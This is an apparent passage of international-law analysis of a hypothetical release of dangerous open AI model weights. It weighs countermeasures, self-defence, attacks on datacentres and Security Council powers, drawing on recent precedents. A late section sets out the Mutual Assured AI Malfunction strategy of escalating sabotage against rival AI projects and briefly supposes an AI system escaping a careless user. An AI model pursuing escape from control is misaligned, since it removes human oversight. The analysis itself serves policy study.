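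In December 2025 EU leaders considered a loan to Ukraine backed by the frozen Russian assets themselves. Ukraine would repay it only if Russia paid reparations. Supporters said this was not confiscation because Russia would keep its claim to the assets. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, objected to the legal and financial risks, and the leaders did not agree on the loan. The EU did make the freeze indefinite that month. Until then, a single member government could have ended it by refusing to renew the sanctions.

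Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow. According to Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026), the court awarded it about €200 billion and ordered immediate enforcement, though Euroclear still contests the claim. In September 2026 the central bank also challenged the EU regulation that prevents it from recovering the money, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). Euroclear's direct costs from sanctions and Russia's responses were €233 million in the first nine months of 2026, mostly provisions for claims in Russian courts.

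As of November 2026 the reserves remain frozen and the EU has not spent them. On 18 November the Commission proposed lending Ukraine another €45 billion. *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that Euroclear told the Parliament the next day that no proposal had adequately explained how EU members would absorb the risk to financial institutions. One campaigner's plan would move the assets to a European custodian and reimburse anyone who suffered losses from the transfer. *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table* (Shandra, 2026) quotes the EU's ambassador to Ukraine, Katarína Mathernová, as saying that adding the assets to talks on the 2028–2034 budget "would make the discussion impossible".

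Despite the large sums involved, this episode is of limited help to B. Freezing has become established practice among Western governments, so B could freeze R's reserves and argue that no rule forbids it. But those governments were responding to an invasion, which plainly violates an obligation owed to all, and the EU still has not spent the reserves themselves. Part of the EU's hesitation is financial, which does not show that the law forbids spending them. B would have the same financial worries about R's reserves and a much weaker claim that R had done wrong.

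### A regional law and a split over cyberspace

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, covers a narrower field. It lets the EU respond as a bloc, including with countermeasures, when a foreign government uses trade or investment pressure to make the EU or one of its members change a policy.

This does little to establish a general right for uninjured states, because the EU has a common trade policy and can argue that pressure on one member injures the whole EU. The instrument would also not cover R's release, which is not economic pressure. It might apply if A were an EU member and R cut off exports to make A drop its complaint.

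Governments disagree more openly about cyberspace. Estonia and Costa Rica, which have both suffered damaging cyberattacks, want allies to be able to respond. Estonia has argued since 2019 that uninjured states may take countermeasures to support the victim. Costa Rica accepts this for breaches of obligations owed to all, and also whenever the victim asks for help. The table combines two sources. Jackson and Paddeu's survey includes some statements that are not specific to cyberspace, and *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024) records where states have been silent.

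| View on countermeasures by uninjured states | Governments |
|---|---|
| Permitted, at least in some cases | Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland, Italy, Poland |
| Open to the idea | New Zealand |
| Doubtful or unsettled | Algeria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Russia, apparently the United Kingdom |
| Not permitted | Canada, China, France |
| No stated view on cyber countermeasures of any kind | Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Pakistan, the African Union |

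These positions can change with a government's interests. According to Chen and colleagues, China strongly opposed cyber countermeasures in 2017 but now usually stays silent, because its own law against foreign sanctions may need the same justification.

Supporters argue, reasonably, that letting allies help is fairer to small countries. A small country may hold none of R's money and have no hackers, so its right to take countermeasures is worth little without allies. Critics answer that powerful states would choose which violations to punish and could use a small country's injury as a pretext to attack their rivals. Both arguments are probably right, which helps explain why small states are divided on the question.

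### What State B could do

B might take its own countermeasure, such as freezing R's reserves. Each state is responsible for its own conduct, so coordinating with A does not excuse B. B needs to show that R broke a duty owed to B, and that uninjured states may respond with countermeasures. The same applies if B joins A in a single hacking operation. Jackson and Paddeu suggest that when two states make essential and concerted contributions, both may be responsible for the whole operation.

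B might instead act at A's request. Jackson and Paddeu call this a proxy countermeasure and find no basis for it in current law. Supporters compare it with collective self-defence, in which an attacked state asks its allies to use force. But every state has a legal interest in the ban on force, so the request limits a right the allies already have rather than creating one. The comparison with a private company that A hires to hack R also fails, because the company, unlike B, does not owe R a duty to respect its sovereignty.

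A dispute over looted gold comes closest to a precedent. After Albania refused to pay the damages the ICJ had awarded Britain in *Corfu Channel*, Britain asked for Albanian gold that it controlled jointly with France and the United States, and both agreed, subject to conditions. But Britain already had a judgment, so other states did not have to rely on its claim that Albania was in the wrong. If a state injured by a weight release won damages and the releasing state refused to pay, an uninjured state would have a better argument for helping to collect them than it has now.

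B's third option is to help A carry out A's own countermeasure. Canada rejects collective cyber countermeasures for now but accepts such assistance, provided the injured state makes the decisions. Article 16 forbids knowingly helping with a wrongful act, but if A's countermeasure is lawful, B does not seem to be helping with one.

Jackson and Paddeu find it plausible that uninjured states could take countermeasures too, but see a difficulty. International law merely tolerates countermeasures, and the right to take them belongs to the injured state because of its special relationship to the wrong. They borrow an example from criminal law theory, in which a mother diverts a train to save her daughter and kills two other children. Even if the law forgives her because she is the child's mother, it need not let strangers help her. The analogy shows that permitting one party to act does not logically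 guarantee permission for another. But there are good reasons to let allies help a weak state enforce its rights, and the example involves killing innocent people, whereas a lawful countermeasure targets the state that did wrong.

B still takes some risk by helping A, because if A is wrong about R's breach, A's countermeasure is unlawful and B may be responsible for assisting it. B also cannot break its promises to R, for example by passing on secrets it received from R under a confidentiality agreement.

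B can reduce this risk because Article 16 applies only if the act would also be wrongful if B committed it. Suppose A suspends an aviation agreement that only A and R have signed. B is not bound by that agreement, so it can help A without becoming complicit, even if A turns out to be wrong. Helping A hack R's download page is riskier, because B also has to respect R's sovereignty. In that case, B could give A technical advice or lend it specialists who work entirely under A's control, since the law then treats the specialists' work as A's. Jackson and Paddeu doubt that a target would accept this distinction if the specialists came from a powerful state. B's safest course is therefore to use retorsion openly in its own name, help A gather evidence and support countermeasures that suspend only A's agreements with R.

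## Could force be justified as self-defence?

Countermeasures cannot involve force, and necessity almost certainly cannot excuse it. Unless R or the Security Council agrees, A can justify bombing R's laboratory, or destroying its processors with malicious code, only as self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A must also report its actions to the Council immediately.

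Four things have to be true for A's claim to succeed:

1. The release is an armed attack, or will lead to one.
2. R is responsible for the attack, or A may strike R's territory even though somebody else carried it out.
3. The attack has begun or is imminent.
4. Force is necessary to stop the attack, and A uses no more than it needs.

A has to prove all this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), writing about the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, puts the burden of justification on the state that uses force. The ICJ applied that burden strictly in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment. In 1987 a missile hit an American-flagged tanker in the Persian Gulf, and six months later a mine damaged an American warship. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed Iranian oil platforms after each incident. The court held that the United States had not proved Iran's responsibility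 for either one. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) explains that a state must identify the specific attacks it is answering and show how its target was connected with them. A's target would be a laboratory that published a file, and the attack, if there is one, would be an outbreak caused by people who are strangers to that laboratory.

### Is a release an armed attack?

In the *Nicaragua* case, the ICJ held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that these differ in their "scale and effects" from lesser ones such as a border skirmish. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right to defend itself against any unlawful use of force.

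The ICJ said in 1996 that the Charter's rules cover any use of force, whatever the weapon. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* lists attacks that most states would accept as armed attacks, including bombardment and cyber operations that kill people or do significant damage. A deliberate epidemic that killed hundreds of people would surely qualify too.

The release is not an armed attack by itself, because publishing a file injures nobody. State A has to argue that the outbreak counts as an attack by state R because R supplied the means.

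The United States made a similar argument in the *Nicaragua* case, claiming that it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels were receiving weapons through Nicaragua. The court accepted that a state commits an armed attack if it sends irregular fighters to carry out grave attacks in another country, or is substantially involved in such attacks. But it held that supplying weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack. Such help may still be an unlawful use of force or intervention, but it does not entitle the victim to respond with force.

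The British judge Robert Jennings dissented. He agreed that supplying arms is not enough by itself, but thought it could become part of an armed attack when a state combined it with other kinds of involvement. He also worried that a strict rule would leave victims defenceless, because the Security Council seldom provides the protection the Charter promised. His objection is serious, but it would not help A much, since R has no other involvement with the group.

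A state that arms rebels chooses who gets the weapons, usually shares their aims and can stop the deliveries. R chose no recipients, does not know that the group exists and cannot cut off the supply after Day 30. If arming a chosen group is not an armed attack, publishing weights to everyone is even further from one.

Publishing a model that helps novices make a pathogen is more dangerous than shipping rifles to one rebel army, because the model could help any malicious person with a computer. A could raise this in reply, and it is a good reason to forbid the release. But the court's test depends on the state's relationship with the attackers, and publishing to everyone creates more potential attackers without giving R any real connection to them.

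The answer might change if R's intelligence service trained the group, suggested targets and published the weights to hide that they were meant for the group. A could then argue that R was substantially involved in the attack, and the publication would be one piece of evidence among several.

A might also cite the war in Afghanistan. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and Britain attacked the Taliban government as well as al-Qaeda, although nobody had shown that the Taliban sent the hijackers. Few governments objected, and the Security Council had already affirmed the right of self-defence in two resolutions. This suggests that states will sometimes accept a weaker link than the ICJ requires. Unlike R, though, the Taliban had spent years sheltering the group behind the attacks and had refused to hand over its leader, Osama bin Laden.

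### Can many small attacks add up?

A long run of smaller crimes may be a more likely result of a release than an outbreak, though an outbreak is the most frightening one. Suppose hundreds of criminals use R's model to break into A's hospitals, banks and water companies. None of the intrusions is grave enough on its own to be an armed attack, so A might try to count them together.

The ICJ has left open the argument that a series of smaller attacks can together amount to an armed attack, but it has never accepted that argument on the facts. In *Oil Platforms*, it considered the 1987 missile strike together with earlier incidents that the United States blamed on Iran, and still did not find an armed attack on the United States. In 2005, it considered Uganda's complaint about a series of rebel raids from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and said that even if the raids were cumulative, they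 were not attributable to the Congo.

The second ruling is the bigger obstacle for A. Adding attacks together makes sense when one enemy keeps its attacks small to avoid a response. The users of R's model don't know each other and have different targets and motives, so A cannot treat their crimes as a campaign by R just because they used the same software.

### Attacks by private users

A might argue that it may use force on R's territory even if R did not attack it, because a private group can commit an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about this argument. In 2004 the ICJ described Article 51 as covering an armed attack by one state against another, and in the Congo case it declined to decide whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces also trigger the right of self-defence.

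Some governments rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Terranova explains that it allows a state to use force against a private group in another country, without that country's consent, if the group has carried out an armed attack and the country is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. She finds the doctrine, stated or implied, in South Africa's defence of a raid into Zambia in 1980, Turkey's operations in northern Iraq in the 1990s and the American raid that killed bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. Other governments, including Brazil and Mexico, have questioned the doctrine, and Terranova calls it controversial.

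Even if the doctrine is law, it lets A strike the attackers but not whoever made their tools. Suppose the group has a hidden laboratory in R and is preparing a second pathogen, and R's government knows this and refuses to act. A would have a reasonable claim to a right to destroy that laboratory. The claim would be just as strong if the group had learned its methods from a textbook, and it would not extend to the developer that trained the model. If the group works in A, the doctrine is irrelevant because A can send its own police.

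Under the doctrine, a state is "unable" if it cannot stop the attackers on its territory, so A could not rely on R's inability to recall the weights. If it could, any state that had ever published a dangerous model would be open to attack for as long as copies existed.

Terranova expects private groups to use AI in attacks that poor countries lack the resources to stop, which would expose those countries to foreign force under the "unable" part of the doctrine. She proposes removing that part, so that a state would lose its protection only if it were unwilling to act. The drawback is that a victim would then have no right to strike attackers in a country whose government wanted to stop them but could not.

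### How soon is imminent?

All of this assumes the outbreak has happened. But A most wants to use force before Day 30, while doing so might still stop the weights from spreading.

Article 51 mentions only an attack that "occurs", and some states and scholars take that literally. The United States and others accept a right to act against an imminent attack, and Terranova describes this view as widely recognised. The right is usually traced to the *Caroline* incident of December 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned an American steamer carrying men and supplies to Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test but insisted that its forces had met it.

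A could point out that Britain struck a private supplier, not the rebels. But the steamer was supplying a particular force that was already fighting, and destroying the steamer interrupted the supply. On Day 20, by contrast, nobody has R's weights yet, and A cannot name an attacker, a target or a date.

### Osirak and the argument from the last chance

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and that Israel had to strike before it started operating because a later attack could spread radioactive material over the city. A makes the same kind of argument about Day 30, that after a certain date force will be useless or much too harmful.

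The Security Council rejected Israel's claim and unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which "strongly condemns" the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* quotes the American view at the time that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that the military capacity to destroy another state does not by itself justify defensive force. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, gave the Council a narrower reason, that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. By her reasoning, a state that had exhausted them might have a better case.

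In 2007 Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria, and hardly any government protested. But Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and Israel did not admit the attack until 2018. Israel also offered no legal defence at the time, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject.

In 2002 the United States proposed a looser test of imminence. President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy said the concept had to adapt to terrorists and hostile states seeking weapons of mass destruction. Under this test, the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting first, even if the time and place of the attack remained uncertain. Yet when the United States invaded Iraq the next year, its main legal argument was that earlier Security Council resolutions had authorised the invasion.

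A panel of senior figures appointed by the UN secretary-general responded to the doctrine in 2004. It accepted force against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop the attack and the response was proportionate. It said a state with good evidence of a more distant danger should take the case to the Security Council, because letting one state act alone would mean letting every state do so. In 2005 world leaders declared that the UN Charter's existing rules were sufficient.

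The debate over what "imminent" means continued. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed considering how probable an attack is, its likely scale, whether it belongs to a pattern, and whether the victim will have another opportunity to prevent it. Britain's attorney general endorsed this approach in 2017.

Bethlehem's factors offer A its best argument, because Day 29 may be the last opportunity to act and the harm could be enormous. But the factors are meant for an attack that somebody is planning. A would be applying them to the risk that an unknown person will one day plan an attack, and R, whose territory A would bomb, does not intend one. This is closer to the 2002 doctrine than to Bethlehem's test, and even that doctrine concerned states and groups that wanted to harm the United States.

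### The case for striking Iran

The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 gave governments a chance to say whether they now accepted a broader right to use preventive force. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The US Mission to the United Nations (2025) told the Security Council that the United States had acted in collective self-defence of Israel and to protect its own security. It cited decades of Iranian attacks and said peaceful measures were exhausted. It also called it "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would leave a nuclear weapon unused.

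On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel's ambassador told the Security Council that they had acted to stop an existential threat "before it became irreversible", according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2026), the United States again invoked both individual and collective self-defence, and argued that any assessment of imminence had to consider Iran's record and the danger of Iran having nuclear weapons and missiles.

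Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, made the fullest American argument in a statement on 21 April, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued that the February attack was not a new use of force, because Iran had attacked Americans directly and through allied militias for years, had fired missiles and drones at Israel in 2024, and had been in an armed conflict with the United States and Israel since at least June 2025. He said the pause after the 2025 strikes was only a ceasefire for negotiations, so the United States did not have to show again that an attack was imminent or that force was necessary. He added that the attack would pass the test of necessity and proportionality anyway.

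Rubinstein wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". But in a footnote he defended something close to preventive force. He argued that the last effective chance to protect a population from nuclear attack by a hostile regime is before the regime obtains the weapon, and that self-defence cannot require a state to wait until a warhead is ready to launch.

Some lawyers outside government took the same side. Rozenberg's *UK will defend its allies* reprints the reasons given by David Wolfson, the British opposition's spokesman on legal affairs. Wolfson said that Iran had attacked Israel before, had threatened to destroy it, had enriched uranium to 60% and had missiles that Israel could not fully stop. He argued that a country facing a pattern of hostile acts cannot be expected to wait for the next attack.

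### The case against

Most international lawyers disagreed. After the 2025 strikes, scholars wrote on the Völkerrechtsblog that "preventive self-defense" had no basis in the Charter or in custom. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* argues that Iran had not attacked either country just before the February strikes, and that no attack was imminent even under the broadest definition of imminence.

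The most detailed reply to Rubinstein, Just Security's article on his memorandum, argues that he confuses two bodies of law. The rules on when an armed conflict exists determine whether the Geneva Conventions apply, and the capture of a single soldier may be enough to start such a conflict. They do not determine who was entitled to use force. For example, Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict before 2022, but that did not make Russia's full-scale invasion lawful. The article adds that President Trump had declared an official end to the 2025 war, that Rubinstein named no Iranian attack on either country since then, and that Omani mediators expected the 2026 talks to continue the following week.

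These objections are convincing. If an old conflict could justify new attacks without a new test of necessity, countries with a long history of hostility could bomb each other almost whenever they liked.

### Has the law moved?

Governments were less clear than the lawyers. PBS's *UN chief condemns U.S.-Israeli attacks on Iran during emergency Security Council meeting* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres said the strikes violated international law. The United Nations' summary of the Council debate, *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*, reports that Pakistan condemned the attacks and Colombia warned against selective interpretations of self-defence. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Russia and China condemned only the American and Israeli strikes, while several other members mainly criticised Iran, which had retaliated against targets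 across the Gulf. Australia's prime minister backed the operation as a way to stop Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon.

Shany and Cohen, in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, write that many states reacted mildly or even supportively to the Iran war, despite a consensus among lawyers that it was illegal. They suggest that a "law of self-preservation" may be emerging. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* replies that they read too much into the lack of condemnation.

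The reply seems right for now, because few governments claimed that the law allowed the strikes. According to ECFR's *War over law*, no European leader argued that the war was lawful, although many avoided calling it unlawful. Britain, which at first refused to let American forces use its bases, also avoided saying explicitly whether it was lawful. Governments may stay silent because they dislike Iran or need American protection.

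Even the United States did not claim a general right of preventive war. It cited past attacks and an existing conflict, and under the *Nicaragua* judgment a state that invokes an accepted exception confirms the rule. Rubinstein's footnote is the clearest evidence for a new right, but he would not have needed his main argument if that right already existed.

The Security Council's record also needs careful reading, because the United States can veto resolutions against itself. The Council condemned the Osirak strike in 1981, with the United States voting in favour. The United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge* notes that the Council condemned Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours in resolution 2817 of 2026. But it could not have passed a similar resolution against the United States, which had itself carried out attacks that year.

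So the law has probably not changed, although attackers seem to face less criticism than they did in 1981. A might reasonably expect a muted reaction if it had powerful friends and R had few.

The Iranian precedent would fit this case poorly even if states came to accept it. Israel and the United States accused Iran of seeking a weapon that it might use against Israel, and pointed to a long record of attacks. R has attacked nobody and has no plan to use its model against A. To cover the release, the new right would have to extend beyond states that might attack to states whose products might help someone else attack.

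That extension would be hard to contain. Davit Khachatryan, in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, warns that force based on a state's expected capabilities, as judged by the attacker alone, "has no limiting principle". The problem would be worse for open models, because companies in many countries publish weights and governments have no agreed test for which models are dangerous. Other states could use A's argument against A's own developers.

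### What force could achieve

Even against a real armed attack, force must be necessary and proportionate. In *Oil Platforms* the ICJ called the necessity requirement "strict and objective", so A's sincere belief that force is necessary is not enough.

Before Day 30, R would point to any alternatives to force that A had not tried. A would have to show at least that it had asked for talks and gone to the Security Council, and that R had refused to delay. A would also have to show that bombing would stop the release. The finished weights of even a very large model fit on a few hard drives, so R could keep copies far from the datacentre that trained it. Destroying the datacentre would stop the release only if A also found every copy or frightened R into giving up, and R might respond by publishing at once.

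After Day 30, force would prevent almost nothing, because bombing R's laboratory would not delete the copies elsewhere. The ICJ considered a similar timing problem in *Nicaragua*. It held that the United States' operations were not necessary to protect El Salvador, because they began several months after El Salvador had defeated the rebels' main offensive.

A might say it wants to deter R's next release. Rubinstein quotes an earlier American view that a defender may consider what force it needs to deter future attacks by the same attacker. But R's next release would not be an attack either. Force used only to punish R for its last release would be an armed reprisal, which the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations forbids.

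If the group is still active after Day 90, A may use the force it needs to stop that group, assuming that self-defence covers private attackers and R will not act. A raid on one hidden laboratory might be proportionate, but bombing R's datacentres would not be. In *Oil Platforms*, the court judged the larger American operation of 1988 disproportionate. The United States had destroyed two groups of platforms and damaged Iranian warships after a mine hit one ship without sinking it or killing anyone.

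A could ask B for military help, since the Charter recognises collective self-defence. But B's right would depend on A's, so if R's release is not an armed attack on A, B would have no right to use force in self-defence either.

### A strike would begin an armed conflict

Once A bombs R, the two states are in an international armed conflict, even if A calls the attack limited. The law of armed conflict then applies equally to both sides, regardless of which side used force lawfully. If A had no right of self-defence, its bombing would normally be an armed attack on R, and R could lawfully defend itself.

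Humanitarian law would also restrict A's choice of targets. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike damaged a third in Bahrain soon afterwards. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* uses these attacks to work out when a datacentre is a lawful target. The datacentre must make an effective contribution to military action, for example through its current or intended use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. Having trained a model in the past is not enough. The prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the building as civilian if its status is in doubt.

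Under these rules, A would often have no lawful target. A university datacentre that trained R's model and now stores the weights for publication does not contribute to R's military action, even if the weights are dangerous. A would have a better case if R's army ran its own AI systems there. But the justification for destroying the centre would then be its military use rather than the weights, and A would still need a right to use force in the first place.

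Striking a datacentre that serves both soldiers and civilians can also disrupt civilian services, as the strikes in the Emirates did to banking and food-delivery apps. The International Committee of the Red Cross would require A to weigh damage to the civilian parts of the building against the military advantage, while the United States and Israel treat a building that cannot be divided as a single military target. On either view, A must consider deaths and damage nearby.

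### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some AI strategists argue that states will sabotage dangerous AI projects whether or not it is legal. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

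The paper describes a series of escalating responses. A worried state would begin by spying on its rival, then secretly degrade the rival's training runs, then openly attack its datacentres or power plants with cyber weapons. Physical strikes would come later and are, in the paper's view, probably unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that states make their thresholds clear, build datacentres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

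Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". Critics at the RAND Corporation had called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and sabotage can be a proportionate response. They compare Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

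This argument uses legal words but is not really a legal argument. "Act of war" is an older term that the UN Charter does not use, and the paper does not say what would make a training run an armed attack. It predicts that norms will adapt to strategic realities, which suggests that existing norms do not yet support its position. It also says that states will sabotage projects they perceive as imminent threats, and that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out the sabotage. Legal self-defence, by contrast, depends on evidence that others can examine and on a report to the Security Council.

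It is also uncertain whether such attacks or threats would work. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives about a 25% chance that they will delay American development of superintelligence by at least six months. He multiplies three estimates: 70% that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States gets there alone, 60% that it will then sabotage American projects, and 60% that the United States will back down. He also thinks that physical strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside current norms, although cyberattacks are already common, and that states have no clear threshold for when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ambiguous threats can still deter, as they do in cyber conflict. Even if they are right, a vague threshold makes it harder for a state to prove afterwards that it had to attack.

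The legal case for sabotage might be stronger if a hostile government had openly said it would use superintelligence to conquer its neighbours and was weeks from succeeding. Its neighbours could then point to an attacker, a plan and little time left to stop it. But R is giving its model away, so the argument about dominance does not apply.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about weight release because of terrorism. They write that publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may pose a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them. They do not propose bombing the publisher, but recommend better security at AI companies and an international agreement not to release models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist.

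Their fear of losing control could extend to some releases. If R planned to publish a model that could carry out AI research without human help, anyone who downloaded it could try to build a more powerful system and lose control of it. A would have a strong reason to stop that release. But an AI system's escape from a careless user would not be an armed attack by R, and A would again be using force against a state because of what strangers might do with its software.

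## Could the Security Council act?

The UN Security Council has the legal power to order R to withhold the weights and to punish R if it refuses, but it would probably not use that power. The Council can act without an attack or even a breach of international law, whereas A cannot claim self-defence because nobody has attacked it. Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, member states gave the Council primary responsibility for keeping the peace and agreed that it acts on their behalf. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

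### Orders that override other treaties

The Council's power to coerce states comes from Chapter VII of the Charter. It must first make a finding under Article 39, usually that there is a threat to the peace. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport and communications. If it considers those inadequate, it can take military action under Article 42. The UN's founders expected members to place troops at the Council's disposal, but this never happened, so the Council authorises willing states to use force instead. In 1990 it authorised states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

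Under Article 25, UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter duties prevail over their duties under other treaties. In 1992 the United States and Britain were demanding that Libya surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya said a 1971 treaty on aircraft sabotage allowed it to try them at home, and asked the ICJ for protection. Before the court ruled, the Council ordered Libya to comply. The court then refused Libya's request because, at that preliminary stage, the duty to obey the Council appeared to outweigh any rights under the treaty.

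A similar order against R would remove most of A's legal difficulties. A could suspend its aviation agreement with R, and its trade measures would fall under the WTO exception for Charter obligations. B could freeze R's reserves without having to show that R owed it any obligation. Article 103 mentions only agreements, so it may not override state immunity, which is a customary rule. But the Council has already gone further than a freeze, ordering states in 2003 to transfer Iraq's frozen government funds to a development fund for the country.

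States must obey what the Council "decides" but may ignore what it "urges". The ICJ said in 1971 that whether a resolution is binding depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions the Council relied on.

The Council could act even if R had done nothing unlawful. It would not have to attribute the firm's conduct to R, so it could treat all three variants alike. It also would not have to decide whether the duty to prevent cross-border harm covers software, or whether the group could have caused the outbreak without the model. A resolution against R would therefore not prove that R owes A compensation.

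### What counts as a threat to the peace

The leading judicial discussion of Article 39 comes from the trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. In 1995 the tribunal's appeals chamber rejected his argument that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. It described a threat to the peace as largely a political concept, which could include a civil war within one country, and it read the measures in Article 41 as examples rather than a complete list. An order to withhold a computer file would therefore be unusual but not impossible. The chamber added that the Council is bound by law and must stay within the UN's purposes and principles.

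The Council has used this freedom for dangers other than war. In 2000, in resolution 1308, it warned that HIV/AIDS could put stability and security at risk if unchecked, but the resolution mostly concerned peacekeepers and the Council did not declare a threat to the peace. In September 2014, in resolution 2177, it did declare the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which had killed more than 2,500 people, to be such a threat. It asked governments to lift travel restrictions and send medical help, but imposed no sanctions, since no government was to blame. In 2020 it described the COVID-19 pandemic in weaker terms, as "likely to endanger" peace and security.

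*Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council's work, cites the Council's treatment of health emergencies as evidence that a threat to the peace need not involve armed force. It also stresses that finding such a threat is more political than legal. After Day 90, A could easily argue from this practice that a deliberate epidemic that has crossed a border is a threat to the peace.

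Nobody is ill between Day 0 and Day 30, so A would do better to rely on the Council's record on weapons of mass destruction. The Council has repeatedly called the spread of these weapons a threat to the peace, even when nobody had used them. A should therefore describe R's plan as giving strangers the means to make a biological weapon, and say as little as possible about AI in general. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) notes that the connection between AI and Article 39 remains underdeveloped, so a resolution that depended on a theory of AI risk would invite a long argument.

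R could make a fair political argument that a general-purpose model is not a weapon and that the Council is stretching its mandate, but it has no court in which to challenge a resolution directly. Courts sometimes review how governments carry out resolutions. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN sanctions list, because he had been unable to contest the evidence against him. The managers of R's firm could bring similar cases if the Council ordered sanctions on them.

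### Resolutions 1373 and 1540

Most Chapter VII resolutions deal with a particular country or conflict, but since 2001 the Council has occasionally written general rules for every state, of the kind governments normally negotiate in treaties.

The Security Council adopted resolution 1373 seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them refuge and refrain from supporting them, actively or passively. The Council took some of these duties from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing, which only four states had ratified at the time, and made them binding on all states.

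Resolution 1540, from April 2004, applies the same method to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It has three main duties:

1. States must not provide "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to make, acquire or use such weapons.
2. States must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things, or to assist or finance them.
3. States must control related materials, including through export controls. The resolution defines these materials to include equipment and technology.

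The main weakness in A's argument under the Biological Weapons Convention is that the treaty bans assistance only to states and international organisations. Resolution 1540 closes this gap by banning support to non-state actors, and it binds every UN member.

### Does resolution 1540 already cover weights?

R would say that it supported nobody, because it does not know who downloaded the file. The duty concerns non-state actors "that attempt" to obtain these weapons, which suggests a group that already exists and has a plan. A could answer that "any form of support" is broad, and that R's own trial showed what the model would do for such a group. R would surely reply that, on that reading, a state could also breach the resolution by publishing a virology textbook.

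A's argument is stronger after Day 90. If R keeps hosting the weights or releases better versions after learning that a group has used the model to make a pathogen, it is knowingly providing something the group can use. A could then also invoke resolution 1373, which obliges states to take steps to prevent terrorist acts, including by sharing information to give other states early warning. If the group counts as terrorist, that is a good basis for demanding R's trial data and download records.

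The duty to control technology seems more applicable, because a model that helps novices make a virus is technology that could be used to produce a biological weapon. But the duty covers only technology that appears in relevant treaties and arrangements or on national control lists. The most relevant arrangement is the Australia Group, an informal body of exporting countries that coordinates controls on chemical and biological items. Its controls exempt technology in the public domain, so R could argue that its weights are exempt once published. This argument is circular, because it assumes that R may publish the weights, but export law has long worked this way.

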